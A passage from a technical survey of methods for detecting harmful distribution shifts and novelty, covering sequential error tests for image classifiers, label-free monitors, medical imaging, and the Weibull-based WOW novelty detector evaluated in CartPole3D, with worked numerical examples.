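The operator can check this after every image, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level. For example, with an error rate of 10% on 1,000 labelled reference images, $U$ might be 12.5%. If the tolerance is five percentage points, the alarm goes off once $L_t$ exceeds 17.5%. The distribution may drift in any way, as long as the observations are independent.

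In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean digits, ran it on altered ones, and counted a change as harmful if errors rose by more than ten percentage points. Only shifting and distorting the digits was consistently harmful, although it looked like the mildest change to a person. In another test, the system gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and a change was harmful if the set missed the right label more than five percentage points more often. Of three levels of fog, only the densest was consistently harmful.

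Averaging over the whole period delays the alarm if the change comes late. If the classifier's error rate is 10% on the first 10,000 images and 30% after that, the average takes another 6,000 images to reach 17.5%, even without a margin for chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at each time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This no longer limits the probability of ever having a false alarm, but it guarantees a minimum average time before one. Shekhar and Ramdas study such detectors in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), where the expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error.

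### Replacing the labels with predictions

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapted this test to unlabelled data in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors, then use labelled reference data to choose a cut-off for flagging images, so that the first model is wrong on most flagged images. In operation, they track the share of images flagged.

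Suppose the second model flags 10% of reference images, with the classifier wrong on 8% of all reference images and right on the other 2%. If the second model later flags 20% of images, the classifier must be wrong on at least 18%, provided that false flags still make up no more than 2% of all images. This condition is the method's central assumption, and fog may violate it. The second model could flag foggy photographs that the classifier still names correctly, causing a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic tests, though they do not claim that the assumption always holds exactly.

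The second model does not have to be very accurate. On celebrity photographs it explained only 35% of the variation in error. When blond men, whom the classifier handled badly, became more common, counting flagged images still worked almost as well as using the true errors. Averaging the predicted errors raised the alarm much later.

On US census data, with classifiers trained in one state and tested in other states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful changes, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging predicted errors detected 1% of them. The method therefore controls false alarms well, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that accuracy has not dropped.

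*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many predicted ones to estimate a model's error rate. Another model labels all the images, and the images that also have true labels show how far its labels distort the error rate. Suppose a classifier's error rate on 1,500 images without true labels is 12% by the predicted labels. On 100 other images, it is 13% by the predicted labels but 20% by the true ones. The estimate is then 12 + (20 − 13) = 19%. This correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the predicted labels are, but more accurate ones reduce its random error.

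One experiment monitored a network as noise in its images gradually increased, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per time step. The loss became harmful at step 600. The method using only the true labels raised an alarm at about step 800. Adding the unlabelled images brought the alarm forward to about step 760, a modest gain for 15 times as much data. The true labels mattered more, since a method without any raised no alarm in the period tested.

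### Approval instead of alarm

The sequential tests assume there has been no harmful change until the evidence shows otherwise. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead requires evidence that the classifier is suitable. It returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive", and too little data leads to "inconclusive".

The filter computes 12 signals from the classifier's output for each image, such as the highest probability and the gap between the two highest logits. A logistic regression trained on labelled images uses them to estimate the probability that the prediction is correct. The filter then compares the average probability on the user's images with the average on test images. It approves the classifier only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that accuracy is lower on the user's images by more than a margin $m$.

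Pouget and colleagues set the margin to zero and ran almost 29,000 experiments on satellite images. The filter never approved a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than three points. It approved a few whose accuracy had fallen by less, and it often failed to approve classifiers that were up to three points more accurate on the user's images than on the test images.

The limit on false approvals depends on the correctness probabilities being right on average for the user's images, which nobody can check without labels. Suppose the probabilities are eight points too high on the user's images but correct on the test images. An operator who tolerates a loss of five points then has to set $m$ to 5 − 8 = −3, so the filter should approve the user's images only if their estimated accuracy is three points higher than that of the test images. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small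 sample from time to time to find this correction, but they did not apply it in their experiments. They designed the filter for covariate shift and say it does not address label shift.

### Images that belong to none of the classes

Most of these methods assume a fixed list of classes. If a classifier cannot reject images, every fox is an error, but ATC counts a fox as an error only if its score is below $t$. Let $a$ be the accuracy on known classes, $u$ the share of unknown images and $q$ the share of unknown images that score above $t$. If ATC is right about the known images, then

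$$\text{estimate} = (1-u)\,a + u\,q, \qquad \text{truth} = (1-u)\,a$$

With $a$ = 80%, $u$ = 25% and $q$ = 50%, the estimate is 72.5%, but the true accuracy is 60%. Measuring agreement between two networks has the same weakness, because a fox that both classify as "dog" counts as correct.

The Suitability Filter can approve a classifier that it should reject. Suppose foxes make up 10% of the images and get an average correctness probability of 0.6. The estimated accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, while the true accuracy falls to 72%. With a margin of five points and enough images, the filter still classifies the model as suitable. In the method of Amoukou and colleagues, flagging a fox does not cause a false alarm because the fox is a real error, but the method misses any foxes that the second model fails to flag.

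If the classifier can reject images, ATC may instead underestimate the share of inputs handled correctly. In the earlier example of a new class that the system always rejects, that share rose from 66% to 73% as the class grew to 20% of the input. ATC would count the correct rejections as errors and estimate 53%.

True labels solve this only if annotators can answer "none of these". Each fox then counts as an error, and the guarantees of Podkopaev and Ramdas and of Zhang and colleagues still hold. If the form offers only "cat", "dog" and "horse", annotators may label the foxes "dog", and the classifier's "dog" predictions for them will count as correct.

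### Monitoring medical images

Hospitals have a strong interest in these methods because scanners and patients change and expert labels are expensive. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou, found that most research detects shifts without assessing their effect on performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) addresses that gap with a monitor based on disagreement between models. The monitor, which was tested on images and health data, is meant to ignore harmless changes and needs no training data once it is running. Its detection rates varied between runs, so it needs careful tuning.

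Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied a model that classifies tumours using images and text. They tracked changes in the input images and in the model's confidence. Changes in confidence were closely related to the loss of performance, and using both measures detected that loss more reliably than testing the images alone.

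Sometimes a hospital only needs to choose between models. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use in a different hospital without any labels from it. The rank correlation with the true order reached 0.943, which for six models means only one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough.

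Developers can also simulate a change before it happens. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) altered X-rays to look as if they came from another scanner or from different patients. The simulations correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every scanner test and in 83% of the tests with different patients. The method requires labelled images and a good guess about what will change, so it is more useful for preparing for a new scanner than for an unforeseen disease.

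### An accuracy estimate or an alarm about unknowns

If a site receives 100,000 uploads a day and estimated accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the operator can expect about 10,000 more wrong labels a day and compare their cost with that of retraining. The operator cannot tell from the estimate whether the site needs a new category or more training images for the existing ones. An alarm about unknown images, if unknown images did trigger it, suggests the need for a new category but gives little information about how many users are getting wrong labels.

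Running both an accuracy estimator and a detector for unknown images helps less than running two independent monitors would, because both usually rely on the same network's outputs. If the network has no fox class and gives a fox a score of 0.95 for "dog", that score raises the accuracy estimate and also causes the detector to miss the fox.

A small random sample with true labels provides both kinds of information. Suppose people check 200 uploads and find 150 correct labels, 30 confusions between known classes and 20 images that belong to no known class. Accuracy is about 75%, give or take six points, and the unknown share is about 10%, give or take four. The sample has to be random. Twenty low-scoring images may show that the uploads now include foxes, but they would greatly exaggerate the error rate and miss every fox that the network confidently labels as a dog.

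## Novelty for a control agent and the extreme-value detector built for one

When an image classifier labels a fox "dog", nobody knows unless a person checks the picture. A control agent's failures are often easier to notice. An agent that balances a pole on a moving cart, for example, fails visibly when the pole falls. Deciding which changes in the agent's environment should trigger an alarm is harder, because gravity could weaken or the cart could get heavier without making the pole any more likely to fall.

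In *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021), Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues proposed definitions for sorting such changes. The group included designers of the EVM and of the assessment rules for batches of images, and they wanted definitions that would suit both classifiers and control agents. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult and Scheirer, 2024) later collected applications to images, handwriting, text and the board game Monopoly, but the pole and cart remain the simplest example.

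### World, observations and agent

In CartPole, a standard test problem for control methods, a cart moves along a line with a pole hinged to its top, and at every step the agent pushes the cart left or right. The state of the world includes gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, the strength of a push and any sideways force on the cart. The agent receives only four numbers, the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Boult and colleagues use the term "perceptual operator" for everything that turns the world into these observations, such as sensors and any processing outside the agent. The agent combines each observation with its internal state to choose an action.

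Let $E$ be the set of world states that have occurred so far, and $D_w$ a measure of how much two world states differ for the purposes of the task. A new state $\check w$ is a world novelty if

$$\min_{w \in E} D_w(w, \check w) > \delta_w$$

that is, if it differs from every earlier state by more than a threshold $\delta_w$. An observation novelty meets the same condition with a second measure, $D_o$, which compares only what reaches the agent, and a second threshold, $\delta_o$. Only someone with full knowledge of the world can calculate the first measure, because the agent has no access to gravity or the masses. The agent, for its part, reports a novelty when an observation puts it into an internal state reserved for unfamiliar conditions. These three judgements can disagree:

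| Name | World | Observations | Agent's report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | novel | novel | novel | a new sideways force that the agent reports |
| Imperceptible | novel | normal | either | a change to a second cart that the agent cannot observe |
| Faux | normal | novel, or reported as novel | either | a transmission fault that distorts a familiar scene |
| Ignored | at least one of the two is novel | | normal | a stronger push that the agent does not report |

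For CartPole, Boult and colleagues start two worlds from the same observed state, take the same action in both and compare the next observations. The dissimilarity $D_o$ is the squared difference averaged over many states. It is the prediction error of an agent that knows one world and acts in the other. Two runs of the same world never differ by this measure, however the pole starts. A push that is 20% stronger registers because the cart speeds up by about 20% more than the agent predicts. Plain distance between observations would be a poor choice for $D_o$ because it depends on the units and would treat a new starting position of the pole as a new world.

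### Regret, and what counts as a nuisance

A wrong prediction does not always lead to a wrong action. Boult and colleagues tested a near-optimal pole-balancing agent that simulates both possible pushes one step ahead and takes the better one. They changed the world without updating the agent's simulation. The agent balanced the pole just as well over a wide range of gravities and push strengths, probably because a pole leaning to the right needs a push to the right whether the push strength is 10 or 12. A constant sideways force lowered performance because it changes which push is correct.

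To separate changes that matter from those that do not, the framework uses regret, which is the loss from the action the agent took minus the loss from the best action available:

$$R(x, a) = \ell(x, a) - \ell(x, a^*)$$

In CartPole the loss $\ell$ is 1 if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart goes beyond the end of its track, and 0 otherwise. Regret counts only avoidable losses, so it is close to zero when the sideways force is stronger than the agent's push and the pole will fall whatever the agent does.

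World regret and observation regret differ when something important is hidden. In an example from Boult and colleagues, an invisible pendulum hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. An agent that knew about the pendulum could have moved the cart away, so world regret is high. No agent limited to the four numbers could have done better, so observation regret is low. The framework defines a nuisance novelty as one for which the two regrets differ significantly, and a managed novelty as one that has little effect on performance. The pendulum is therefore a nuisance in this technical sense, even if it keeps knocking the pole over.

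Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, found the framework too imprecise to use. It gave no method for setting the thresholds, and comparing each new state with every earlier one took too much computation. They replaced the definition of nuisance novelty with a statistical rule. The agent's regret $R_a$ is now simply the share of time for which the pole was not balanced, which also takes care of the impossible task. A change $x$ is a nuisance novelty if

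$$|R_a(x) - \mu_a| < 2\sigma_a \quad\text{and}\quad |R_w(x) - \mu_w| > 2\sigma_w$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations in the normal world. In other words, the agent performs within its normal range while world regret, $R_w$, leaves its own. World regret depends on how long the pole stayed up and on the evaluators' knowledge of what they changed, but the paper has no formula for combining the two. If a missed change adds to world regret, the two definitions classify some simple cases as follows:

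| Change | World regret counts | Nuisance in 2021? | Nuisance in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cart colour, absent from the observations | balancing only | no | no |
| New cart colour, absent from the observations | balancing and missed changes | yes | yes |
| Slightly stronger push, not reported | balancing only | no | no |
| Slightly stronger push, not reported | balancing and missed changes | only if observation regret ignores missed changes | yes |
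| Hidden pendulum that often fells the pole | balancing only | yes | no |

The example of the cart's colour comes from Boult and colleagues. No detector can recognise a new colour from positions and velocities alone, so an agent that receives only those inputs should not be penalised for missing it.

The stronger push is visible in the observations but harmless. If world regret includes a penalty for missed changes, the push is no longer a nuisance once the agent reports it, so "detecting a nuisance novelty" is almost a contradiction. If world regret instead rises whenever the evaluators change something, every harmless change is a nuisance, whether or not the agent reports it. The second reading fits the 2022 paper better, because the paper's results include detections of nuisance novelties.

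Other researchers use the term differently. *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024) treats novelty as a relation between a particular agent and its environment. Under its definition, a nuisance neither helps the agent complete its task nor prevents it from doing so, and a colour that the agent cannot represent would not be a novelty at all. *NovelGym* (2024) requires that a nuisance affect neither the task nor the agent's representation of the world. The colour qualifies as a nuisance under this second definition, but the stronger push may not, since it upsets the agent's predictions.

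*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) treats a novelty as a nuisance when it causes false alarms. If someone knocks over a camera and the picture rotates, the activities in it are still familiar, so the rotation is a nuisance novelty if the system keeps reporting new kinds of activity. Two papers that report results on nuisance novelty may therefore be measuring opposite failures.

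### A cart among moving balls

CartPole3D places the problem in a simulated room. The cart can move along two axes on the floor, while balls fly around it and can knock the pole over. The agent can push the cart in one of four directions or not push it. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, and performance is the share of those steps for which the pole stays up.

The simulator can produce images, but the agents in this work received only 37 to 73 numbers. Of these, 37 describe the cart, the pole and the walls, and each ball adds six for its position and velocity. The WOW agent therefore has no image classes, embeddings or softmax scores to work with, and its results are not evidence about computer vision. It reuses only the statistical methods of the earlier work on images, fitting Weibull distributions to extreme values and comparing score distributions by KL divergence.

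The WOW agent controls the cart by lookahead. It sets a copy of the simulator to the state it has just observed, tries each action, and scores the outcome by how upright the pole is and how close the cart comes to a collision. It usually looks one step ahead, but looks two steps ahead when a collision is likely or it has judged the world to be novel. Its predictions contain errors even in a normal world, because the test system rounds positions and velocities and the copy cannot reproduce the state exactly. The detector has to distinguish real changes in the world from this noise.

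Boult and colleagues compared the agent's control with that of a deep Q-learning network (DQN), which learns by trial and error to estimate how well each action will turn out. The DQN had two layers of 512 units. After 500,000 training steps, it kept the pole up for an average of 160 of 200 steps. It had no novelty detector.

### From 64 measures to one alarm

The detector monitors 64 quantities: 34 static ones that describe where the objects are at the start of an episode; nine dynamic ones that record the lowest and highest velocities; and 21 prediction errors, the differences between what the lookahead predicted and what happened. Because the number of balls can vary, the detector keeps only the smallest and largest values across all balls instead of following each one separately.

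Boult and colleagues ran 3,000 trials in the unchanged world to learn what is normal, and recorded the first 40 steps of each. They fitted a Weibull distribution to the 100 most extreme values of each measure. Longer recordings would have contained more collisions, which also produce extreme values. About 50 collisions still occurred, too few to model separately.

The theoretical justification for this step is loose. Boult and colleagues argue for the Weibull because dissimilarities cannot fall below zero, but a lower bound gives no information about the largest values. They accept that velocities have no obvious upper limit and that other distributions might suit some measures better, and say they used the Weibull throughout for simplicity. The same tail size also covers a different share of the data for different measures. A hundred values are 3.3% of 3,000 starting positions, but only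 0.08% of 120,000 readings if a measure has one reading per step.

At each step in operation, the detector adds up the Weibull probabilities of all 64 measures. An ordinary reading contributes almost nothing, and one well beyond the training extremes contributes nearly 1. The sum can exceed 1, so it is a score rather than a probability.

An alarm based on single steps would often go off falsely. Suppose each measure falls in its outlier range only 0.27% of the time, as a Gaussian variable does beyond three standard deviations. A full episode has 64 × 200 = 12,800 readings, so about 35 would be outliers even if nothing had changed. Forty normal episodes contain 512,000 readings, so even an outlier rate of one in half a million would produce roughly one false outlier.

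The detector therefore judges an episode as a whole. It summarises the scores from the episode's steps by their mean and standard deviation, then compares them with scores from normal episodes using the KL formula from the assessment rules of Jafarzadeh and colleagues. A few outliers change the divergence little, but a general rise in the scores increases it clearly. Suppose normal scores have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10. An episode with a mean of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.105 has a divergence of 0.004, while one with 0.09 and 0.15 has a divergence of 0.30.

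Finally, the detector converts the divergence into a probability of novelty and blends it with those of earlier episodes. The paper does not give the weights. For example, if the running value keeps 70% of its old level and takes 30% from the new episode, one episode with a probability of 0.9 would raise it from 0 to 0.27, and four in a row would raise it to 0.68. With an alarm threshold of 0.6, a single unlucky collision would not trigger an alarm, but a lasting change would trigger one after four episodes. Under the rules for image batches, one extreme batch is enough to trigger an alarm.

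Episodes in which the pole falls within 40 steps provide too few scores for a stable comparison, and the way the detector handles them makes it less sensitive in very unstable worlds. Boult and colleagues compensated by raising the probability of novelty after several failures in a row. They call this increase ad hoc and say a proper model would need many more runs.

### The blind test

The test was part of SAIL-ON, a programme on novelty that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, explain that the programme kept information about the novelties from the teams building the agents. For this test, a team at Washington State University created the novelties and ran the tests, and a team centred on the University of Colorado Colorado Springs built the WOW agent without knowing what the novelties would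 be.

The names of the four types of novelty are easy to misread. The balls count as independent agents, and an agent novelty changes something about them, such as their number or size. An action novelty changes what the balls do, for example by making them aim at the cart instead of moving at random. A relation novelty changes a static relationship between several objects. Holder and colleagues give the example of a chess game in which rooks and bishops swap starting positions. An interaction novelty changes behaviour that involves several objects, for example by making the balls coordinate their movements.

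Each type had three levels of difficulty. The paper's description of the sample size is confusing, but the published rates are consistent with 30 trials for each combination of type and difficulty, or 360 in all. A trial consisted of 200 episodes, of which the first 20 to 40 were normal.

| Novelty | Difficulty | Detected | Mean delay in episodes, as published | Trials in normal performance range | WOW performance | DQN performance |
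|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | easy | 100% | 3.77 | 98% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Agent | medium | 100% | 3.73 | 92% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Agent | hard | 100% | 3.77 | 88% | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Action | easy | 100% | 15.27 | 80% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Action | medium | 100% | 6.40 | 42% | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Action | hard | 100% | 4.03 | 17% | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Relation | easy | 0% | – | 98% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Relation | medium | 0% | – | 100% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
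| Relation | hard | 10% | 7.43 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Interaction | easy | 0% | – | 98% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Interaction | medium | 3% | 5.10 | 98% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Interaction | hard | 0% | – | 98% | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The detector caught every agent and action novelty, but only 3% of relation novelties and 1% of interaction novelties. It raised no false alarms, but with 30 trials per setting, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% per trial at 95% confidence. The normal episodes are alike in all 12 settings, so it is reasonable to pool them, which lowers the limit to about 0.8%. Each trial has only 20 to 40 normal episodes, so this limit still allows up to one false alarm in roughly 3,600 episodes, which may be too many for an agent in continuous use.

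Among action novelties, the "hard" ones were the quickest to detect and caused the largest drop in performance. The evaluators had defined difficulty by how little the new world differed from the old one, assuming that smaller differences would be harder to notice.

The few detections of relation and interaction novelties came late. The published average delay for interaction novelties is 5.10 episodes, but only one trial raised an alarm, and the delay of a single trial must be a whole number. The published averages make sense if Boult and colleagues divided by all 30 trials and counted undetected changes as zero. In that case, the interaction alarm came 153 episodes after the change, and the three alarms for hard relation novelties came after 74 episodes on average. An alarm 153 episodes late could easily be due to chance.

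### Why the detector missed two types

The WOW team had guessed wrongly what "relation" and "interaction" would mean. They expected relation novelties to include a tilted floor or altered friction, which would show up in the prediction errors. They expected interactions to be collisions between the balls and the cart, and included collision measures to detect them. They now suspect that the interaction novelties took place among the balls.

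Keeping only the smallest and largest value across all the balls discards that information. Suppose four balls usually move independently and then begin to circle the room in formation. Their highest speed and the range of their positions may stay the same, in which case none of the 64 measures changes. The formation is still present in the full observations, which list every ball separately. Under the 2021 framework, the formation is an ignored novelty, whereas the cart colour is an imperceptible one. Better measures could reveal the formation, and the team planned to treat the balls separately in later work.

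According to the abstract, the system detects nearly all non-nuisance novelties and "many nuisance novelties". Boult and colleagues describe the relation and interaction types as nuisances, but the detector caught only four of those 180 trials. The claim is more defensible if every trial in which the agent's performance stayed in its normal range counts as a nuisance, because the detector caught about two in five of those. They include about 84 of the 90 trials with agent novelties and 41 of the 90 with action novelties, all of which the detector flagged. The paper uses both descriptions of a nuisance without reconciling them.

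The agent also had to describe what had changed. Human scorers judged that it named the right object and property in every trial with an agent or action novelty, and in none with a relation or interaction novelty. It did not try to say how the property had changed, such as whether the balls had become faster or slower.

### The Gaussian comparison

Boult and colleagues also built an otherwise identical version that uses Gaussian distributions instead of the Weibulls. It initially raised a false alarm in every trial. They then changed it to ignore any reading within three standard deviations of the mean.

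| Detector and novelty | False alarms | Detected | Mean delay, as published | Mean delay per detected trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, agent | 0% | 100% | 3.76 | 3.8 |
| Weibull, action | 0% | 100% | 8.57 | 8.6 |
| Gaussian, agent | 28% | 72% | 2.67 | 3.7 |
| Gaussian, action | 23% | 77% | 4.91 | 6.4 |

The Gaussian version's false-alarm and detection rates add up to 100% in every setting, so it never missed one of these changes. Its detection rate is lower only because a trial with a false alarm cannot count as a detection.

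The published delays also make the Gaussian version look faster than it was, because trials with false alarms were evidently averaged in as zeros. When the average includes only trials in which the novelty was detected, as in the official SAIL-ON measure, the Gaussian version no longer leads on agent novelties. It still leads on action novelties, but only because of the easy setting, where it took about 7 episodes and the Weibull version took 15. In the hard setting, the Weibull version was faster, taking 4 episodes while the Gaussian version took 6.

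Boult and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the data. Some measures have much thicker tails than a Gaussian. If a measure follows a double exponential distribution, 1.4% of its values lie beyond three standard deviations, about five times the Gaussian share. Other measures have firm limits. Suppose the walls and the size of normal balls keep their centres between −4.5 and 4.5, and the centres are spread evenly over that range. Three standard deviations is then 7.8, which is outside the room. The Gaussian rule therefore cannot flag the position of a smaller, novel ball that reaches 4.8, but a Weibull fitted to the values near 4.5 can.

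Thick tails could well explain the false alarms. The second effect should have caused missed detections, but none occurred for agent and action novelties, presumably because other measures revealed the same changes.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the distribution, because the two versions differ in other ways too. The Gaussian version scores a reading 0 within three standard deviations and almost exactly 0.5 anywhere beyond, so it practically counts outliers, while the Weibull version distinguishes mild extremes from severe ones. The two also differ in how rare a reading must be before it contributes to the score.

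A fairer test would set both alarms to the same false alarm rate and then compare delays. It would also include a version that fits no distribution and just ranks each reading among the values from the 3,000 normal trials. If ranking did as well, extreme value theory would not be the reason for the good results. The original test does show that treating these measures as Gaussian was a poor choice, at least with the alarm threshold the team used.

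The paper reports that the Gaussian version detected none of the relation or interaction novelties, which is difficult to explain. A quarter of trials had a false alarm within the first 20 to 40 episodes, or about one per 100 normal episodes. These novelties seem to have been almost undetectable, so false alarms should have continued at that rate over the roughly 170 episodes after the change. About four out of five of the remaining trials with these novelties should then have had an alarm by chance, which the scoring would have counted as a detection. Perhaps the false alarms cluster at the start of a trial, before the running value has settled.

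### Changed surroundings and lost competence

The trials with agent novelties are the best evidence of what the alarm responds to. The detector flagged all 90, although the agent performed within its normal range in 93% of them by Boult and colleagues' rule. The detection delay was just under four episodes whether average performance was 0.83 or 0.64. An alarm meant that the balls had changed, but it gave an operator little information about whether the agent could still balance the pole.

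The figure of 93% understates how much the changes hurt the agent's performance, because the rule for counting a trial as normal is too lenient to register most of the loss. With relation and interaction novelties, which hardly affected the agent, performance averaged between 0.85 and 0.90, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 within each setting. With hard agent novelties it averaged 0.64, yet 88% of those trials counted as normal. The normal range must therefore be very wide, probably because it reflects variation between single episodes, which one collision can end.

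The ad hoc rule for repeated failures makes the results on action novelties harder to interpret. In the hard setting the pole stayed up for only about 64 steps on average, so many episodes must have ended very early, and the rule probably applied often. The rule responds directly to lost competence, regardless of the 64 measures, which would explain why the alarm came sooner as performance fell, a pattern that did not appear with agent novelties. Boult and colleagues do not report a test without the rule, so it is unknown how much the Weibull distributions contributed to these detections. The Gaussian version presumably used the rule too, which may have made the two detectors look more alike on action novelties than they are.

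The detector did not flag relation and interaction novelties. Most of them were harmless, but that is not why it missed them, since it cannot estimate harm from the 64 measures. If balls in formation had begun to trap the cart, the measures would still have missed the formation, and the detector would have raised an alarm only once collisions and falls occurred.

Detecting novelty also did little to improve control. The WOW agent did better than the DQN with every type of novelty except action novelties, where the two were about equal. Its lead was as large with relation novelties, which it almost never detected, as with agent novelties, which it always detected. The lead probably comes from lookahead and from avoiding the balls. Holder and colleagues similarly report that, across SAIL-ON as a whole, performance after a change does not depend directly on detecting the change accurately. Some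 agents coped because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed.

In the 2024 talk *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, Scheirer says that novelty detection is not inherently useful. An agent also has to work out which novelties need a response, which requires an estimate of regret. Scheirer lists choosing a threshold for regret as an unsolved problem.

In CartPole3D, the agent could estimate the harm from its own record of how long the pole stayed up in each episode, but the novelty alarm can be faster when the drop in performance is small. Suppose performance in single episodes normally averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A drop to 0.83, as with easy agent novelties, would take about 40 episodes to stand out clearly from chance, whereas the detector raised its alarm after four. A drop to 0.64 would stand out after about three episodes, so the operator could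 have learned as much, and as quickly, from how long the pole stayed up.

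## Other ways for control agents to notice novel conditions

The WOW agent had exact positions and velocities to check, but a robot that works from camera images does not. Researchers have tried four kinds of signal for such agents. Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick up a white cup:

| Signal | Catches | Misses | False alarms from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual observations | a green cup | a cup that looks the same but weighs more | a new poster on the wall |
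| Errors in the agent's predictions | the heavier cup, once the arm lifts it | a change the arm has not yet encountered | ordinary views that were rare in training |
| Falling task success | anything that makes the arm fail more often | changes the arm copes with | a run of bad luck |
| Inconsistent actions | an arm that keeps changing its plan | a steady movement towards the wrong cup | a sensible change of plan |

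Only the third signal, a fall in reward, measures harm directly, and it is usually the slowest. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent may go a long time between rewards, and that by the time rewards fall it may be too late to recover. They also found that the randomness of an agent's action choices had little to do with how surprising its observations were, so an agent can act decisively in conditions it has never seen.

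### Comparing imagined and observed states

A world model is a network that predicts the next state of the world from what has happened so far and the agent's action. The WOW agent made such predictions with a copy of the simulator, whereas a world model learns to make them from experience. Zollicoffer and colleagues mainly used DreamerV2, which compresses the current image $x_t$ into a code $z_t$ and summarises earlier images and actions in a history $h_t$.

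The model's best estimate of the code uses both the history and the image. The detector compares this estimate with three poorer ones, which use only the history, only the image, or neither. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the KL divergences of the best estimate from these three, the detector raises an alarm when the following bound fails:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)]}_{A} \le \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)]}_{C} - \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)]}_{B}$$

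Here $h_0$ is an empty history. $A$ measures surprise, the divergence between the model's prediction without the image and its estimate with it. Moving $B$ to the left gives $A + B \le C$, so the divergence from leaving out the image plus the divergence from leaving out the history must not exceed the divergence from leaving out both.

Suppose an agent walks towards a door, with $A = 2$, $B = 8$ and $C = 30$. There is no alarm, because $A + B = 10$ is below $C$. If the door vanishes, the prediction from the history still includes a door, and $A$ might jump to 25. The sum is then 33, which exceeds $C$, and the alarm goes off. If $B$ alone exceeds $C$, the alarm goes off however small $A$ is.

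The bound has no threshold to tune, which is useful because tuning one requires some idea of what the novelties will look like. Its theoretical guarantee is weak, though, because it assumes a perfectly trained model that predicts so well from history that the image adds no information, which is impossible in a world with any randomness. The case for the bound therefore depends on the experiments.

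Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in normal environments and then ran them for 300 episodes in altered ones. They used MiniGrid, a small grid world where the agent needs a key to open a door, and four Atari games, with changes such as invisible cars or unlimited oxygen. They also used DeepMind Control, where simulated bodies balance, stand, walk or run, and the agent saw them only as images.

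They compared the bound with two other detectors. RIQN, from 2021, uses several networks to predict each feature of the observation and adds up the errors over time. PP-Mare, their own simpler alternative, does a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the image the world model predicted and the one it reconstructs after receiving the real image. Both need thresholds, which the researchers tuned.

The bound's false positive rate was at most 1% in every normal environment. RIQN's averaged 31% in Atari and 28% in DeepMind Control, and reached 52% in MiniGrid. The table shows some of the delays, in time steps, and AUROCs:

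| Change | Bound: delay | Bound: AUROC | RIQN: delay | RIQN: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari), invisible cars | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | 2.9 | 0.94 |
| Seaquest (Atari), gravity | 45.8 | 0.95 | 157.3 | 0.39 |
| Walker, high friction | 5.9 | over 0.99 | 13.6 | 0.72 |
| Walker, low noise | 17.6 | 0.57 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Cart-pole, high damping | 25.0 | 0.77 | 1.7 | 0.52 |
| Quadruped, high damping | 112.9 | 0.51 | 103.0 | 0.49 |

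The bound raised the alarm sooner than RIQN for all 12 Atari changes. In DeepMind Control, RIQN was faster for 12 of the 24 changes, but some of that speed is no advantage, because a detector that often raises false alarms will also raise one soon after a change. RIQN's false positive rate for the cart-pole was as high as 68%, and with high damping its scores separated normal from altered environments little better than chance. RIQN's advantage with slight noise is more convincing because its AUROC was also higher. Neither detector could recognise the change in damping for the four-legged body.

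The bound also ran about 500 times faster than RIQN in Atari and 1,300 times faster in DeepMind Control. With a transformer-based world model, however, it needed 3 to 13 steps to detect changes in Freeway that it had detected almost immediately with DreamerV2. It does not work with world models that generate images directly instead of codes, so the researchers used PP-Mare for those.

A world model learns only about places the agent visits. In one MiniGrid test, the agent had always walked from left to right through a door, so it had rarely seen the other side. The intended novelty was a goal that no longer worked, but the detector often flagged the unfamiliar view through the door instead. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 91% when the researchers trained the agent from both sides. An alarm can therefore mean that the agent has explored too little, even if the world has not changed.

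### Falling success in Angry Birds

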